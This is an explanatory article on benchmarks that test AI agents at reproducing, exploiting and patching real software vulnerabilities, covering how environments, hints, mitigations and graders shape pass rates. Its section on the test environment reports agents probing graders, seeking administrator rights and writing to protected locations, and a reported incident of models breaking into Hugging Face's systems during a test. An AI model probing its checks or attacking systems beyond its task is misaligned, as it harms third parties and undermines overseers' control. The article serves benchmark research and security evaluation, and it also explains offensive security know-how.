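# Benchmarking AI agents on real software vulnerabilities: how the test environment and the success criteria shape what a pass rate means

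## What a vulnerability reproduction test is and how one run goes

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break the program's security. A vulnerability reproduction test measures whether an AI agent can demonstrate such a flaw after other people have found, reported and fixed it. Researchers rebuild the unfixed version of the program in an isolated environment, tell the agent something about the flaw, and record a success if the agent produces an input that triggers the flaw. The agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves under those conditions.

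The usual point of comparison is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2026), a collection of 1,507 such tasks from 188 open-source projects. The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have since reported CyberGym results in their system cards, where companies describe a new model's abilities and risks.

### From flaw to fix

Anyone who finds a vulnerability can request a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier for it, and the vulnerability then gets an entry in the public CVE list. An entry contains little more than a short summary and links to the reports, blog posts and forum threads that give the technical detail (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, 2018). The US government's National Vulnerability Database imports the list, and its analysts add further information.

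The program's developers write a patch, which is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. Patches are often tiny. In CyberGym, the median patch changes seven lines in a single file, while the median project has 387,491 lines. The pre-patch version is the program just before the change, and the post-patch version is the program just after it.

A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input that shows that a vulnerability exists, usually by making the program crash. For a program that opens images, it might be a malformed image file. Reproduction means producing a PoC for a known vulnerability. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to do something the attacker has no right to do, such as run their own code. Many vulnerabilities are made public without a PoC. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 13 databases and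 found PoC reports for only 21.1% of 234,982 CVE entries. Anyone who wants to check one of the others has to create a PoC.

A program can read a few bytes past the end of a block of memory without crashing. Testers therefore compile it with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program when it makes certain errors, mostly in its use of memory, and report what went wrong. CyberGym uses the sanitizer as the basis of its oracle, the mechanism that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

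Sanitizers also do this job in fuzzing, an older way of finding flaws in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for errors. Google has run a public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016, and it has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. The service stores a PoC for each vulnerability and keeps checking the project until the flaw is gone. All of CyberGym's tasks come from this archive, so every task had a working PoC, a pre-patch version and a post-patch version before any AI model saw it.

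Each attempt takes place in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container ensures that every attempt starts from the same state and stays isolated from other systems. A language model only produces text, so software called a scaffold repeatedly passes the model's commands to the container and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The run ends when the agent submits its final answer or reaches its budget, which is a limit on steps, time, tokens, money or attempts.

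### One run, from description to score

Wang and colleagues published a shortened record of one successful run. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold for programming agents, and was tested on GraphicsMagick, a program that converts and edits images. It received a one-sentence description that named the faulty function and its missing length check. It also received the full pre-patch source code and a script for submitting files to a running copy of the program.

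The agent first searched the source code for the function's name and read the code around the matches. It then looked through the project for anything related to the image format and found a sample file among the project's tests. It tried to inspect that file byte by byte, but the viewing tool was not installed, so it installed the tool and tried again. Once it had seen how the format was laid out, the agent wrote a small file of its own and submitted it. The program did not crash, and the environment returned an exit code and the program's output. The agent changed the file and submitted it again. This time the sanitizer stopped the program and reported a read beyond the end of a block of memory. The agent wrote a brief summary and finished.

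That summary doesn't affect the score. The grader runs the submitted file twice, and the file must cause a sanitizer crash in the pre-patch version but not in the post-patch version. The second run is meant to show that the crash comes from the target vulnerability, the flaw that the task is about. If the file still crashed the patched program, it would probably have hit another flaw, or the patch would have been incomplete. Large programs contain enough undiscovered flaws for both to happen. The GraphicsMagick file passed, which added one success to a score out of 1,507.

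This run is not typical. With the same model and scaffold, and at most 100 steps per task, the agent solved 9.4% of the benchmark. In many of its failures, the agent spent its steps on attempts that led nowhere, stopped to ask the user for facts it could have found in the code, or printed files so large that they left no room for anything else in the model's working memory. The published case is also one of the easier ones, because its PoC is very short. GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of the tasks whose reference PoC is under ten bytes long, 11.1% of those between ten and a hundred bytes, and 2.7% of those above 100,000 bytes. A longer PoC usually means that the program does more elaborate checking and decoding before it reaches the faulty code, and the agent's file has to get through all of these steps. Scores have risen a great deal since then. *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security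 Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company TrendAI reached 97% in August 2026.

### Why researchers use old vulnerabilities

Agents are tested on flaws already fixed in up-to-date software mainly because their answers can be checked by running the program twice. This takes seconds and doesn't require an expert.

There is no comparable test for open-ended discovery, where an agent looks for flaws that nobody has reported. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, and it produced 56 crashes. They then had to go through the crashes by hand to find the causes and remove duplicates, which left 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 vulnerabilities. These counts can't be converted to pass rates because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 431 projects contained.

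Researchers who compare fuzzing tools have long faced a related difficulty, because what a fuzzer finds depends heavily on chance. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials with statistical tests, each trial lasting at least 24 hours unless researchers can justify less. They didn't recommend a specific number of trials but used 30 themselves, as *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzer evaluations, notes. Thirty 24-hour trials take 720 hours of computing for one tool on one program. More recent work suggests that fewer trials could be enough, but that they may need to be longer. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), five trials produced much the same benchmark scores as twenty, but even 47 hours was too short for one of the target programs. Reproduction is cheap by comparison. A full pass through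 CyberGym cost Wang and colleagues about $3,000 in model fees, or roughly $2 a task, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

In exchange for that convenience, researchers give up testing whether an agent can find a flaw on its own. The agent starts out knowing that the program has a flaw, what kind it is and roughly where to look, because somebody has already established all of this.

Wang and colleagues also chose reproduction because people find it hard. They write that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. Readers of CyberGym will see this human reference point most often, but it comes from a different task. Mu and colleagues had five experienced analysts work through 291 vulnerabilities with CVE entries. The analysts tested each one several times, first with the information from one website, then with five websites combined,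 then with every reference they could follow. Five hours is the average for all the tests on one vulnerability. There were 1,427 tests, so a single test took about an hour. The slowest part was setting up the environment and compiling the old software correctly, which CyberGym's agents never have to do.

The analysts had it easier in another respect, because they normally started with a PoC that somebody else had written. If the reports contained none, Mu and colleagues recorded a failure, reasoning that it is "extremely difficult to infer the PoC based on the vulnerability description alone". The CyberGym task is to infer the PoC from a description and the source code. The analysts' first pass, which also covered 77 vulnerabilities without CVE entries, reproduced 202 of 368. They then spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, about 12 hours each, and raised the share reproduced to 95.9%.

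Participants in Dang and colleagues' study needed an average of 3 hours per vulnerability when the published PoC was code to run and 5.5 hours when it was a series of manual steps, not counting time spent setting up the environment. Of 150 vulnerabilities, 42 could be reproduced from the reports as written and 118 in the end, some with help from a language model. The participants also had a PoC report to start from, so five hours is a poor baseline for an agent's time on a CyberGym task, though it does suggest that reproduction is slow, skilled work.

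### Neighbouring tasks

Reports on AI and security often mention reproduction alongside discovery, patching, exploitation and capture-the-flag puzzles, but an agent can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Automated discovery of vulnerabilities has advanced quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a pipeline that validated 948 Linux vulnerabilities in one run, each of which could let a user with limited rights gain higher ones. The pipeline also wrote patches for them, and the work cost $1.2 million in model fees. Some benchmark builders try to make tasks resemble discovery while keeping a known answer. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) turns disclosed reports into bug-hunting tasks in very large programs such as browsers, then uses a language model to judge whether the agent's PoC concerns the target vulnerability.

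In a patching task, the agent writes the fix. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on both patching and reproduction, using the same 200 vulnerabilities. For patching, the agent gets a working PoC and passes if the repaired program compiles and the PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer. The best agents passed 34.0% of the patching tasks and 18.0% of the reproduction tasks, in which they had to write the PoC themselves. Patching has its own grading problem because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the underlying bug, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

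The gap between tasks can be much wider. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, used 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid the people who reported them, and split the work into detecting a flaw, exploiting a given flaw and patching a given flaw. OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90% on patching and 32.5% on exploitation. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a 920-task successor to CyberGym, covers finding, triggering and patching a vulnerability.

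Exploitation is roughly the next step after reproduction. In *ExploitGym* (2026), by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, the agent starts with an input that already triggers the vulnerability and has to develop it into an attack that runs unauthorized code. The agent shows that it succeeded by retrieving a flag, a secret value that should be readable only after a successful attack. An exploit may also have to get past several mitigations, which are standard defences in real systems that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how much further an agent has to go from a crash to an exploit in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 ever ran arbitrary code, and only inside OpenAI's own scaffold.

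For web applications a crash is seldom the point. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, accept any of eight kinds of damage, among them taking the site offline and logging in as its administrator. (Lee and colleagues warn that two unrelated projects share the name CVE-Bench; the other one deals with patches.)

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from security competitions. Designers plant a flaw in a usually small program and hide a flag behind it. These puzzles have an intended solution and little irrelevant code, whereas the median CyberGym project has 1,117 files, nearly all unrelated to the flaw.

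Even the reproduction task varies between benchmarks. In *ReproBench* (2026), which covers 30 vulnerabilities in the built-in software of internet-connected devices, the agent receives a CVE identifier and a task prompt, with no outline of how to proceed. The six benchmarks below differ in where their vulnerabilities come from and in what the agent must submit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the vulnerabilities | What the agent must produce | Makers |
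|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 open-source projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz archive | An input that crashes the pre-patch version and not the post-patch version | Wang and colleagues, UC Berkeley |
| SEC-bench | 200 | CVE entries for 29 projects in C and C++ | A PoC or a patch, depending on the task | Lee and colleagues, University of Illinois and Purdue University |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Critical-severity CVE entries for web applications | An attack that achieves any of eight outcomes | Zhu and colleagues, mainly University of Illinois |
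| BountyBench | 40 | Paid reports on 25 systems with bug bounty programmes | An exploit or a patch, depending on the task | Zhang and colleagues, led from Stanford University |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, 193 from the Linux kernel | An exploit that retrieves a flag by way of the target vulnerability | Wang and colleagues, UC Berkeley and three other academic institutions, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
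| ExploitBench | 41 | V8 vulnerabilities reported since 2024 | As many as possible of 16 graded steps, up to running arbitrary code | Lee and Brumley, Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public at the time of testing, scored very differently on two of these benchmarks. On ExploitGym it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or 17%. The total rises to 226, or 25%, if every captured flag counts, including those it reached through a flaw other than the target, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). On ExploitBench the same model ran arbitrary code on 18 of 41 vulnerabilities, or 44%, and on 21 when the results of two versions of the test are combined. The choice of software does not explain the gap, because the model solved 38 of the 185 V8 tasks in ExploitGym, or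 21%.

Pass rates also vary within one benchmark. On the same 300 CyberGym tasks, with the same scaffold and step limit, GPT-5 solved 7.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 22.0% at a high one. All of these numbers are accurate for the conditions under which they were measured, but it is unclear what any one of them implies about what the model can do.

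## How the test environment is built

The analysts in Mu and colleagues' study spent the most time setting up and compiling old software. Benchmark builders do this work once, and every agent then starts from the finished environment. While building the environment, the builders also decide which vulnerabilities to include and how closely the tested program resembles the one people actually run, and both decisions affect the pass rate.

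### From an OSS-Fuzz report to a CyberGym task

OSS-Fuzz reruns its stored PoC on each day's version of a project, which dates the fix to a single day. A busy project can take in many commits (recorded changes to the code) in a day, so Wang and colleagues used a binary search to find the one with the fix. They tested the PoC on a commit halfway through the list, discarded the half that couldn't contain the fix, and repeated the process on what remained. With 16 commits, this takes about four tests. The search ends at the first commit where the PoC no longer triggers a vulnerability.

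The team compiled the code from just before and just after that commit with sanitizers and reran the OSS-Fuzz PoC on both versions. Some vulnerabilities date from 2017, and a program rebuilt years later may not crash as it once did, so this check removes tasks that no longer work. The team also removed duplicates, where several reports led to the same commit or similar programs crashed in much the same way.

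The commit at which a PoC stops working may not be the one that fixed the flaw. An unrelated change could make the program reject the PoC file before reaching the flaw, and the search would stop at that commit. The next filter partly guards against this by requiring the commit message to describe a vulnerability. GPT-4.1 judged the messages, guided by examples the team had labelled by hand. The team told it to reject messages that contained only a link, covered several fixes, or were as vague as "Fix illegal memory access". It then reworded the accepted messages into the descriptions that agents receive.

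Two of the researchers checked the filter by reading 150 cases it had kept and 150 it had rejected. Six of the 150 kept cases lacked the information needed to locate the flaw, which gives the reported precision of 96%. At the same error rate, about 60 tasks in the whole benchmark would have a description that doesn't help the agent find the right code. Ten of the rejected cases were good enough to keep. These errors probably matter less than the kind of vulnerability the filter selects, because many developers don't explain their fixes clearly and CyberGym covers the vulnerabilities of those who do.

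Most of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from ARVO, an earlier academic collection that packages OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities as reusable container images but has no tasks or scoring. ARVO supplied vulnerabilities from before August 2024 for 1,368 tasks. The CyberGym team collected another 139 more recent vulnerabilities, the latest from April 2025. Lee and Brumley report that ARVO contains more than 5,000 vulnerabilities, so CyberGym seems to have left out well over half of them.

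The choice of source also limits the kinds of flaw in the benchmark. OSS-Fuzz depends on sanitizers, so CyberGym consists almost entirely of memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. Two of its 28 crash types account for 745 tasks, or nearly half. One is reading past the end of a block of heap memory, which a program requests while it is running, and the other is using memory before anything has been stored there. Three projects (GNU Binutils, Ghostscript and FFmpeg) supply 260 tasks. When Wang and colleagues rebalanced the results across projects and crash types, their conclusions held, so the comparison between models doesn't seem to depend on this mix. But CyberGym doesn't test agents on flaws that sanitizers can't detect, such as missing permission checks.

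### Where the agent works and where the target runs

The task would be easier than intended if the agent could open the patched program or alter the grader. In CyberGym, the agent works in its own container with the source code, and a script sends each file the agent submits to a separate server that runs the program. The server needs about 10 terabytes of disk to hold the environments for all the tasks.

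Wang and colleagues' benchmark also has a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. This version uses four containers per task: one for the agent's workspace, one each for the pre-patch and post-patch programs, and one that passes files to those programs. The agent's container shares a network only with the file-passing container, so the agent can't reach either program directly. In April 2026 the maintainers fixed a bug that had made this version test the wrong PoC, and they declared all earlier results invalid.

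Web applications need a different arrangement because they usually depend on several programs running at once. For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues host each application in a set of target containers, typically one for the application, one for its database and others for supporting services. If an attack works only when somebody visits a tampered page, they also simulate the victim. The agent receives a web address and interacts with the site over the network, as an outside attacker would.

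All 40 vulnerabilities come from CVE entries published within about six weeks in May and June 2024, and the team left out any it couldn't reproduce. Setting up each application and writing a working exploit for it took 5 to 24 hours of work, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole benchmark. This helps to explain why it has only 40 tasks, while CyberGym's largely automated process produced 1,507.

CVE-Bench's grader runs in the same container as the web application so that it can check for damage. The task instructions forbid attacking the grader, but agents still spent steps analysing it. One agent tended to scan every port (a numbered network entrance to a machine) even though the instructions named the right one. Agents had only 30 steps per task, so these wasted steps can lower the pass rate without revealing much about whether the agent could have exploited the vulnerability.

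ExploitGym requires the agent to produce a working attack. Sanitizers would stop the program before the attack could succeed, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all 520 of ExploitGym's ordinary programs without them. The agent gets the source code, the build scripts and the compiled program, and can experiment on them freely, but the flag exists only on a remote copy of the target. This copy runs in another container for ordinary programs and V8, and in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for the Linux kernel. If an attempt leaves the target in a bad state, the agent can ask for a reset.

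The builders also had to remove shortcuts that don't involve the vulnerabilities. They test V8 in its standalone shell, d8, and disabled the shell's built-in functions for reading files and running system commands. They left out mruby, a scripting-language interpreter, because its scripts can run commands without exploiting anything. CyberGym has 42 mruby tasks, but this shortcut doesn't help there because only a sanitizer crash counts as success.

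The test environment also includes the hardware. ExploitGym gives each agent container four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The main runs end after two hours, so an agent on a faster machine could compile and test more in that time.

ExploitBench packages everything for each bug in a single image of about 80 gigabytes and relies on file permissions to separate the agent from the grader. The agent can edit, rebuild and debug its own copy of V8, while the grader runs each submission on binaries that the agent can't change. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 19 cases in which an agent probed the grader's settings or tried to gain administrator rights, plus two attempts to write to protected locations. The permissions blocked all of these attempts, some of which came in runs where nobody had asked the agent to test the boundaries.

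### Rebuilding the same bug later

A finished container image doesn't change, but rebuilding it from its instructions can produce a different image, because those instructions usually fetch whatever versions of the compiler and libraries are current that day. A different version can change how a program arranges its memory, and then a bug that used to cause a crash may have no visible effect. Lee and Brumley describe this drift as a difficulty for both ARVO and CyberGym. The ExploitGym team had similar trouble rebuilding old programs without sanitizers and had to work through missing dependencies, incompatible build tools and stale files from earlier builds.

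ExploitBench pins every dependency, meaning it records the exact version to use. Its build instructions specify an exact copy of the base operating system and take system packages from a dated archive. They also fix the versions of the V8 source code, its build tools and every library that V8 lists as a dependency. Anyone who rebuilds an environment years from now should get the same software as in the original build.

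Pinning dependencies matters when people compare scores over time. If a laboratory tests one model in 2026 and its successor in 2028, rebuilding the environment each time, changes in unpinned dependencies could account for part of the difference in pass rate. Exploits are especially sensitive to such changes because they often depend on the exact memory layout, while many crashes don't.

A pinned target is less realistic in one respect, because the agent knows exactly which build it is attacking and can test on an identical copy, while a real attacker may have to guess. Lee and Brumley say they don't grade whether an exploit would still work if the version were uncertain, and they warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks on deployed systems.

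### Whether every task has a solution

Impossible tasks lower a pass rate however skilled the agent is. Wang and colleagues ruled them out of CyberGym by confirming that every task's OSS-Fuzz PoC works on the rebuilt programs. A score of 100% is therefore possible in principle, and TrendAI's 97% comes close. It is less certain that an agent can reach 100% within a given budget. The longest reference PoC is a megabyte, and the team cites earlier research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to find vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects.

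CVE-Bench offers the same assurance by way of its 40 reference exploits.

ExploitGym can't guarantee that every task is solvable. Each task comes with an input that triggers the vulnerability, but a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code. Most of the ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, where nearly six in ten tasks end in a sanitizer report of an invalid read. A flaw that only lets a program read the wrong memory doesn't by itself give an attacker control, although the sanitizer reports only the first error it meets, so a more serious one may lie behind it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from vulnerabilities that can't be exploited. In V8, agents did better on bugs reported by people than on bugs found by a fuzzer. The team attributes this to human reports being more likely to concern a clear security problem.

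Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks have a known exploit because they come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working attacks on Linux. For most of the benchmark, the best evidence that a task can be solved is that an agent has solved it. Across all the team's runs, including some that lasted six hours, agents solved 239 different tasks, so at least 27% of the 898 tasks are solvable, and possibly all of them are. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is 17% of the total and 66% of those that any agent solved. Its pass rate on solvable tasks must lie between those two figures, and nothing published narrows the range much.

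The uncertainty also affects how the benchmark scores judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a vulnerability couldn't be exploited. A security team would value that conclusion if it were right, but ExploitGym records a failure either way. One advantage of the missing exploits is that a model is less likely to have seen a full solution during training.

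ExploitBench has a smaller version of the same problem. In the main test, Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code by exploiting 18 of the 41 bugs, so those 18 allow it under the test conditions. Those runs don't show whether the other 23 do. But because Lee and Brumley grade 16 separate steps, a bug that is never fully exploited can still help distinguish a model that gets nowhere from one that gets most of the way.

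### Fuzzing entry points and real interfaces

The program in a CyberGym container is usually a fuzzing harness rather than software that people use. Developers write a harness to test a library. It is a small program that takes a file and passes its contents directly to one part of the library's code. In the GraphicsMagick run, for instance, the agent's file went through a harness instead of the command that a user would type.

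This makes the agent's job simpler, since the file doesn't have to pass the checks a complete application would apply first. A successful PoC shows that the library contains the flaw, but not whether an attacker could get the same bytes to that code in a finished product. ExploitGym's ordinary programs have the same limitation, even though the agent there has to produce a full attack.

Lee and Brumley raise this objection to harness-based benchmarks and chose V8 partly because of it. An attacker reaches V8 by getting someone to open a web page containing JavaScript or WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run. ExploitBench requires the agent to attack through the same two languages. But like ExploitGym, it runs V8 in the standalone shell, so neither benchmark tests whether an agent could get through the rest of Chrome.

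CVE-Bench has the most realistic test environment of the four, because its agents interact with complete applications through their normal web interfaces. But each task took hours of manual work to build. The fuzzing harnesses already existed for hundreds of projects and came with inputs known to crash them. Without such existing material, it would be hard to build a benchmark with more than a thousand tasks.

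### Mitigations off and on

ExploitGym can switch mitigations on or off for each task, and its main results come from runs with them off. These mitigations include address randomization, stack canaries and V8's heap sandbox. Address randomization places code and data at unpredictable locations. A stack canary is a secret value that, if changed, shows that nearby memory has been overwritten. The heap sandbox is meant to confine the damage from corrupted memory to one region.

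Wang and colleagues then turned on standard mitigations and reran the tasks each model had solved. The table gives the number of successes before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
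| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With mitigations on, Claude Mythos Preview solved 29% of the tasks it had solved with them off, and GPT-5.5 solved 18% of its own. Across all 898 tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's pass rate fell from 17% to 5% and GPT-5.5's fell from 13% to 2%. The lower figures assume that a model that failed a task with mitigations off would also have failed it with them on. This is mostly reasonable because mitigations only add obstacles, but each result comes from a single attempt and depends partly on luck, so rerunning all 898 tasks might have produced a few more successes.

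Luck also distorts the comparison in the other direction. The second round included only tasks that a model had just solved, and some of those would have failed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. ExploitBench gives a rough idea of how often: on the 18 bugs where Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code at all, it typically did so in two runs out of three. The mitigations clearly stopped most of the attacks, but the fall from 157 to 45 probably overstates their effect. Rerunning the same tasks with mitigations still off would show by how much.

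Wang and colleagues write that, with mitigations on, agents across all models still succeeded on 37 tasks in ordinary programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. Each number equals the sum of the models' separate successes in that column, so a task that two models solved is counted twice. The numbers could equal the count of distinct tasks only if no two models had solved the same one, which is unlikely, given that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 solved tasks in common with mitigations off. The table implies that the models solved between 50 and 69 distinct tasks in total with mitigations on.

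Lee and Brumley instead leave every deployed defence on. They argue that turning off a mitigation such as the V8 sandbox changes which ability a benchmark measures, because getting past the defences is much of the work in attacking a modern browser. One of ExploitGym's own cases supports their argument. GPT-5.4 developed a complete attack from a V8 bug that had caused a crash only in a debug build of the engine, but the attack stopped working once the team restored the defences.

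Testing with mitigations off is still useful for comparing weaker models. With mitigations on, four of ExploitGym's seven models scored zero, so their scores can't be used to rank them or detect early progress. ExploitBench avoids this problem by giving credit for intermediate steps. A benchmark that records only success or failure needs some easier tasks, and turning off mitigations is one way to create them. Anyone who quotes the resulting pass rate should say that it measures attacks on weakened software.

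Claude Mythos Preview scores much higher on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym's V8 tasks, and mitigations can't explain the gap. ExploitBench always has them on, and turning them on in ExploitGym widens the gap by lowering the model's pass rate on the V8 tasks from 21% to 9%. Other differences between the benchmarks must be responsible. Possible causes include that ExploitBench shows the agent the patch and counts the best of three runs.

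### Network access and project history

The vulnerabilities in these benchmarks and their patches are all public, so an agent with unrestricted internet access might look up the answer. Blocking all access prevents this, but the agent may then fail only because it can't install an ordinary tool that the environment lacks.

In CyberGym's published run, the agent installed a missing viewing tool with the system's package manager, so the container could reach a source of software packages. It is unclear from the run how much else the container could reach.

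ExploitGym routes all outgoing traffic through a proxy, which checks each connection against a list of permitted destinations. Agents can install standard system and Python packages and download the tools needed to build V8, and the proxy blocks everything else. Wang and colleagues say they restrict access to reduce security risks and to stop agents from finding solutions through web searches. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts an example of the security risk from July 2026, when OpenAI models taking an internal test on ExploitGym with limited internet access broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

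ExploitBench's container comes with compilers, debuggers and several builds of V8 already installed, so agents have less need for an internet connection. The agents don't have administrator rights, and some tried to install packages as administrator but failed. Lee and Brumley don't state whether the container can reach the internet. In CVE-Bench, the agent needs a network to reach its target, and Zhu and colleagues set the limits in the task instructions, which permit attacks only on the given website.

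A project's commit history inside the container can also reveal the fix if it extends past the vulnerable version. CyberGym's standard task supplies an archive of the pre-patch source code and withholds the patch. ExploitGym also withholds the patch by default.

ExploitBench includes the history up to and including the fix, and the prompt contains the patch. This puts the agent in the position of an attacker who studies a new update to attack people who haven't installed it. The history can also give away more than the flaw's location, because developers often add a test with a fix to make sure the bug doesn't return, and that test may itself trigger the bug in the old version. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests but decided it was cleaner to keep each commit whole. As a result, reaching the lowest steps on their scale is weak evidence of skill. All nine models reached the patched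 code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, including models that almost never got as far as a crash.

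## What the agent is told before it starts

An agent that knows which function contains a flaw has an easier job than one that has only the source code. The information condition is everything the agent receives about the task before its first step. It may include the source code, a description of the flaw, a crash record, the patch, or an input that triggers the flaw. A pass rate applies only to the information condition under which it was measured, because the same agent can score several times higher when researchers tell it more.

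### CyberGym's four levels

In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues define four difficulty levels by how much the agent is told. Each level adds information to the one before, so level 0 is the hardest and level 3 the easiest. The pass rates below are 2025 results for GPT-4.1 with OpenHands.

| Level | What the agent receives | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pre-patch source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | All of the above and a short description of the vulnerability | 9.4% |
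| 2 | All of the above and the crash trace from the reference PoC, with function names, files and line numbers | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of the above, the patch and the post-patch source code | 17.1% |

With the same model, scaffold and vulnerabilities, the agent solved nearly five times as many tasks at level 3 as at level 0. Adding only the description multiplied its score by 2.7.

Even when given the patch, the agent failed on more than 80% of the tasks. The patch shows where the flaw is, so on most tasks the agent's main difficulty must have been building an input that reaches and triggers it. Extra material can also use up steps. At level 3 the agent made about ten failed file searches per run, compared with eight at level 1 and six at level 2.

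Most newer scores are for level 1, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% at that level in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. An agent that scores 90% at level 1 can gain at most ten percentage points from the crash trace and the patch. The gap between levels 0 and 1 would now be more informative, but companies rarely report it.

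Hints still helped a 2026 model in another benchmark, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which modelled its information levels on CyberGym's. In its web tasks, the agent starts with only the address of a site. At the next level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and after that the type of flaw on each page. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI solved 16.1% of the web tasks, and 33.0% with more concrete hints. In a separate set of tasks, the agent tries to spread through a simulated company network. With hints that included a map of the network and specific CVEs, the same agent's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

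### The situation each level stands for

Level 0 represents open-ended discovery, but the grader still runs the file on both versions of the program, so finding a different, equally real flaw normally counts as a failure. The prompt also includes an instruction to stop after causing a crash, so an agent that hits another flaw first may never look for the target. For both reasons, 3.5% could be well below the rate at which GPT-4.1 finds any flaw at all. However, level 0 is easier than real discovery in one respect, because the agent knows from its instructions that the program contains a vulnerability.

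Level 1 represents a researcher who has read a public report that came without a PoC, but its descriptions are patch messages reworded by GPT-4.1. The model was told to keep the names of functions and files and to leave out how to fix the flaw. Developers who write patch messages know where the bug was, whereas someone who reports a bug may know only what went wrong. Half of the descriptions are 24 words or shorter.

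One of the public descriptions in CVE-Bench, for a WordPress plugin for online courses, states that "multiple functions" lack a permission check but doesn't name any of them. The GraphicsMagick description in CyberGym names the function and the missing check. Level 1 is therefore probably easier than working from a typical CVE entry. Running the same tasks with public CVE text, where it exists, would show how much easier.

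Some descriptions point the agent to the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, compared the materials of all 1,507 tasks with the flaw behind each reference crash. They counted 110 tasks in which the description and the patch both concern a different flaw. An agent at level 1 cannot detect this mismatch, but at level 2 it can see the crash trace for the intended flaw. Part of the gain from level 1 to level 2 may therefore come from correcting bad descriptions.

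Level 2 represents a fuller bug report. Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Mu and colleagues, in which the exact location of the vulnerable code counted as necessary for a complete report. But a crash trace exists only because someone already has an input that crashes the program, so Level 2 fits cases where the reporter shares the trace but keeps the input private.

Level 3 of CyberGym, like ExploitBench, represents an attacker working from a newly released patch. A real attacker might have to work out which of many changes fixes a security flaw, and often wouldn't have a crash trace. Level 3 gives the agent both the right patch and the trace. No level gives the patch without the trace, so the results don't show how much the patch would help on its own.

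*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four and objects that levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution". That objection is fair if the test should represent a developer confirming a bug report. For an attacker who works from published fixes, withholding the patch would be unrealistic because it is already public.

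### BountyBench's graded hints

BountyBench also adjusts difficulty by changing how much information the agent gets. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code and the running system but no hint about the flaw. The next condition adds the flaw's category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of fewer than 1,000 kinds of weakness. Another adds the title of the original bug report. In the Exploit task, the agent gets the entire report, including the steps for reproducing the flaw, which are often unclear or incomplete.

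With up to three attempts per task, the eight agents scored between 0% and 12.5% on Detect and between 32.5% and 67.5% on Exploit. GPT-4.1, in the team's own scaffold, scored 0% on Detect and 55% on Exploit. Codex CLI with OpenAI's o3 model ranked first on Detect and fourth on Exploit, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the team's scaffold ranked first. But Codex CLI solved only five of the 40 tasks on Detect, and no other agent solved more than two, so the Detect ranking could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues expect the conditions with fewer hints to become more useful for comparing agents as scores on the easier ones approach their maximum.

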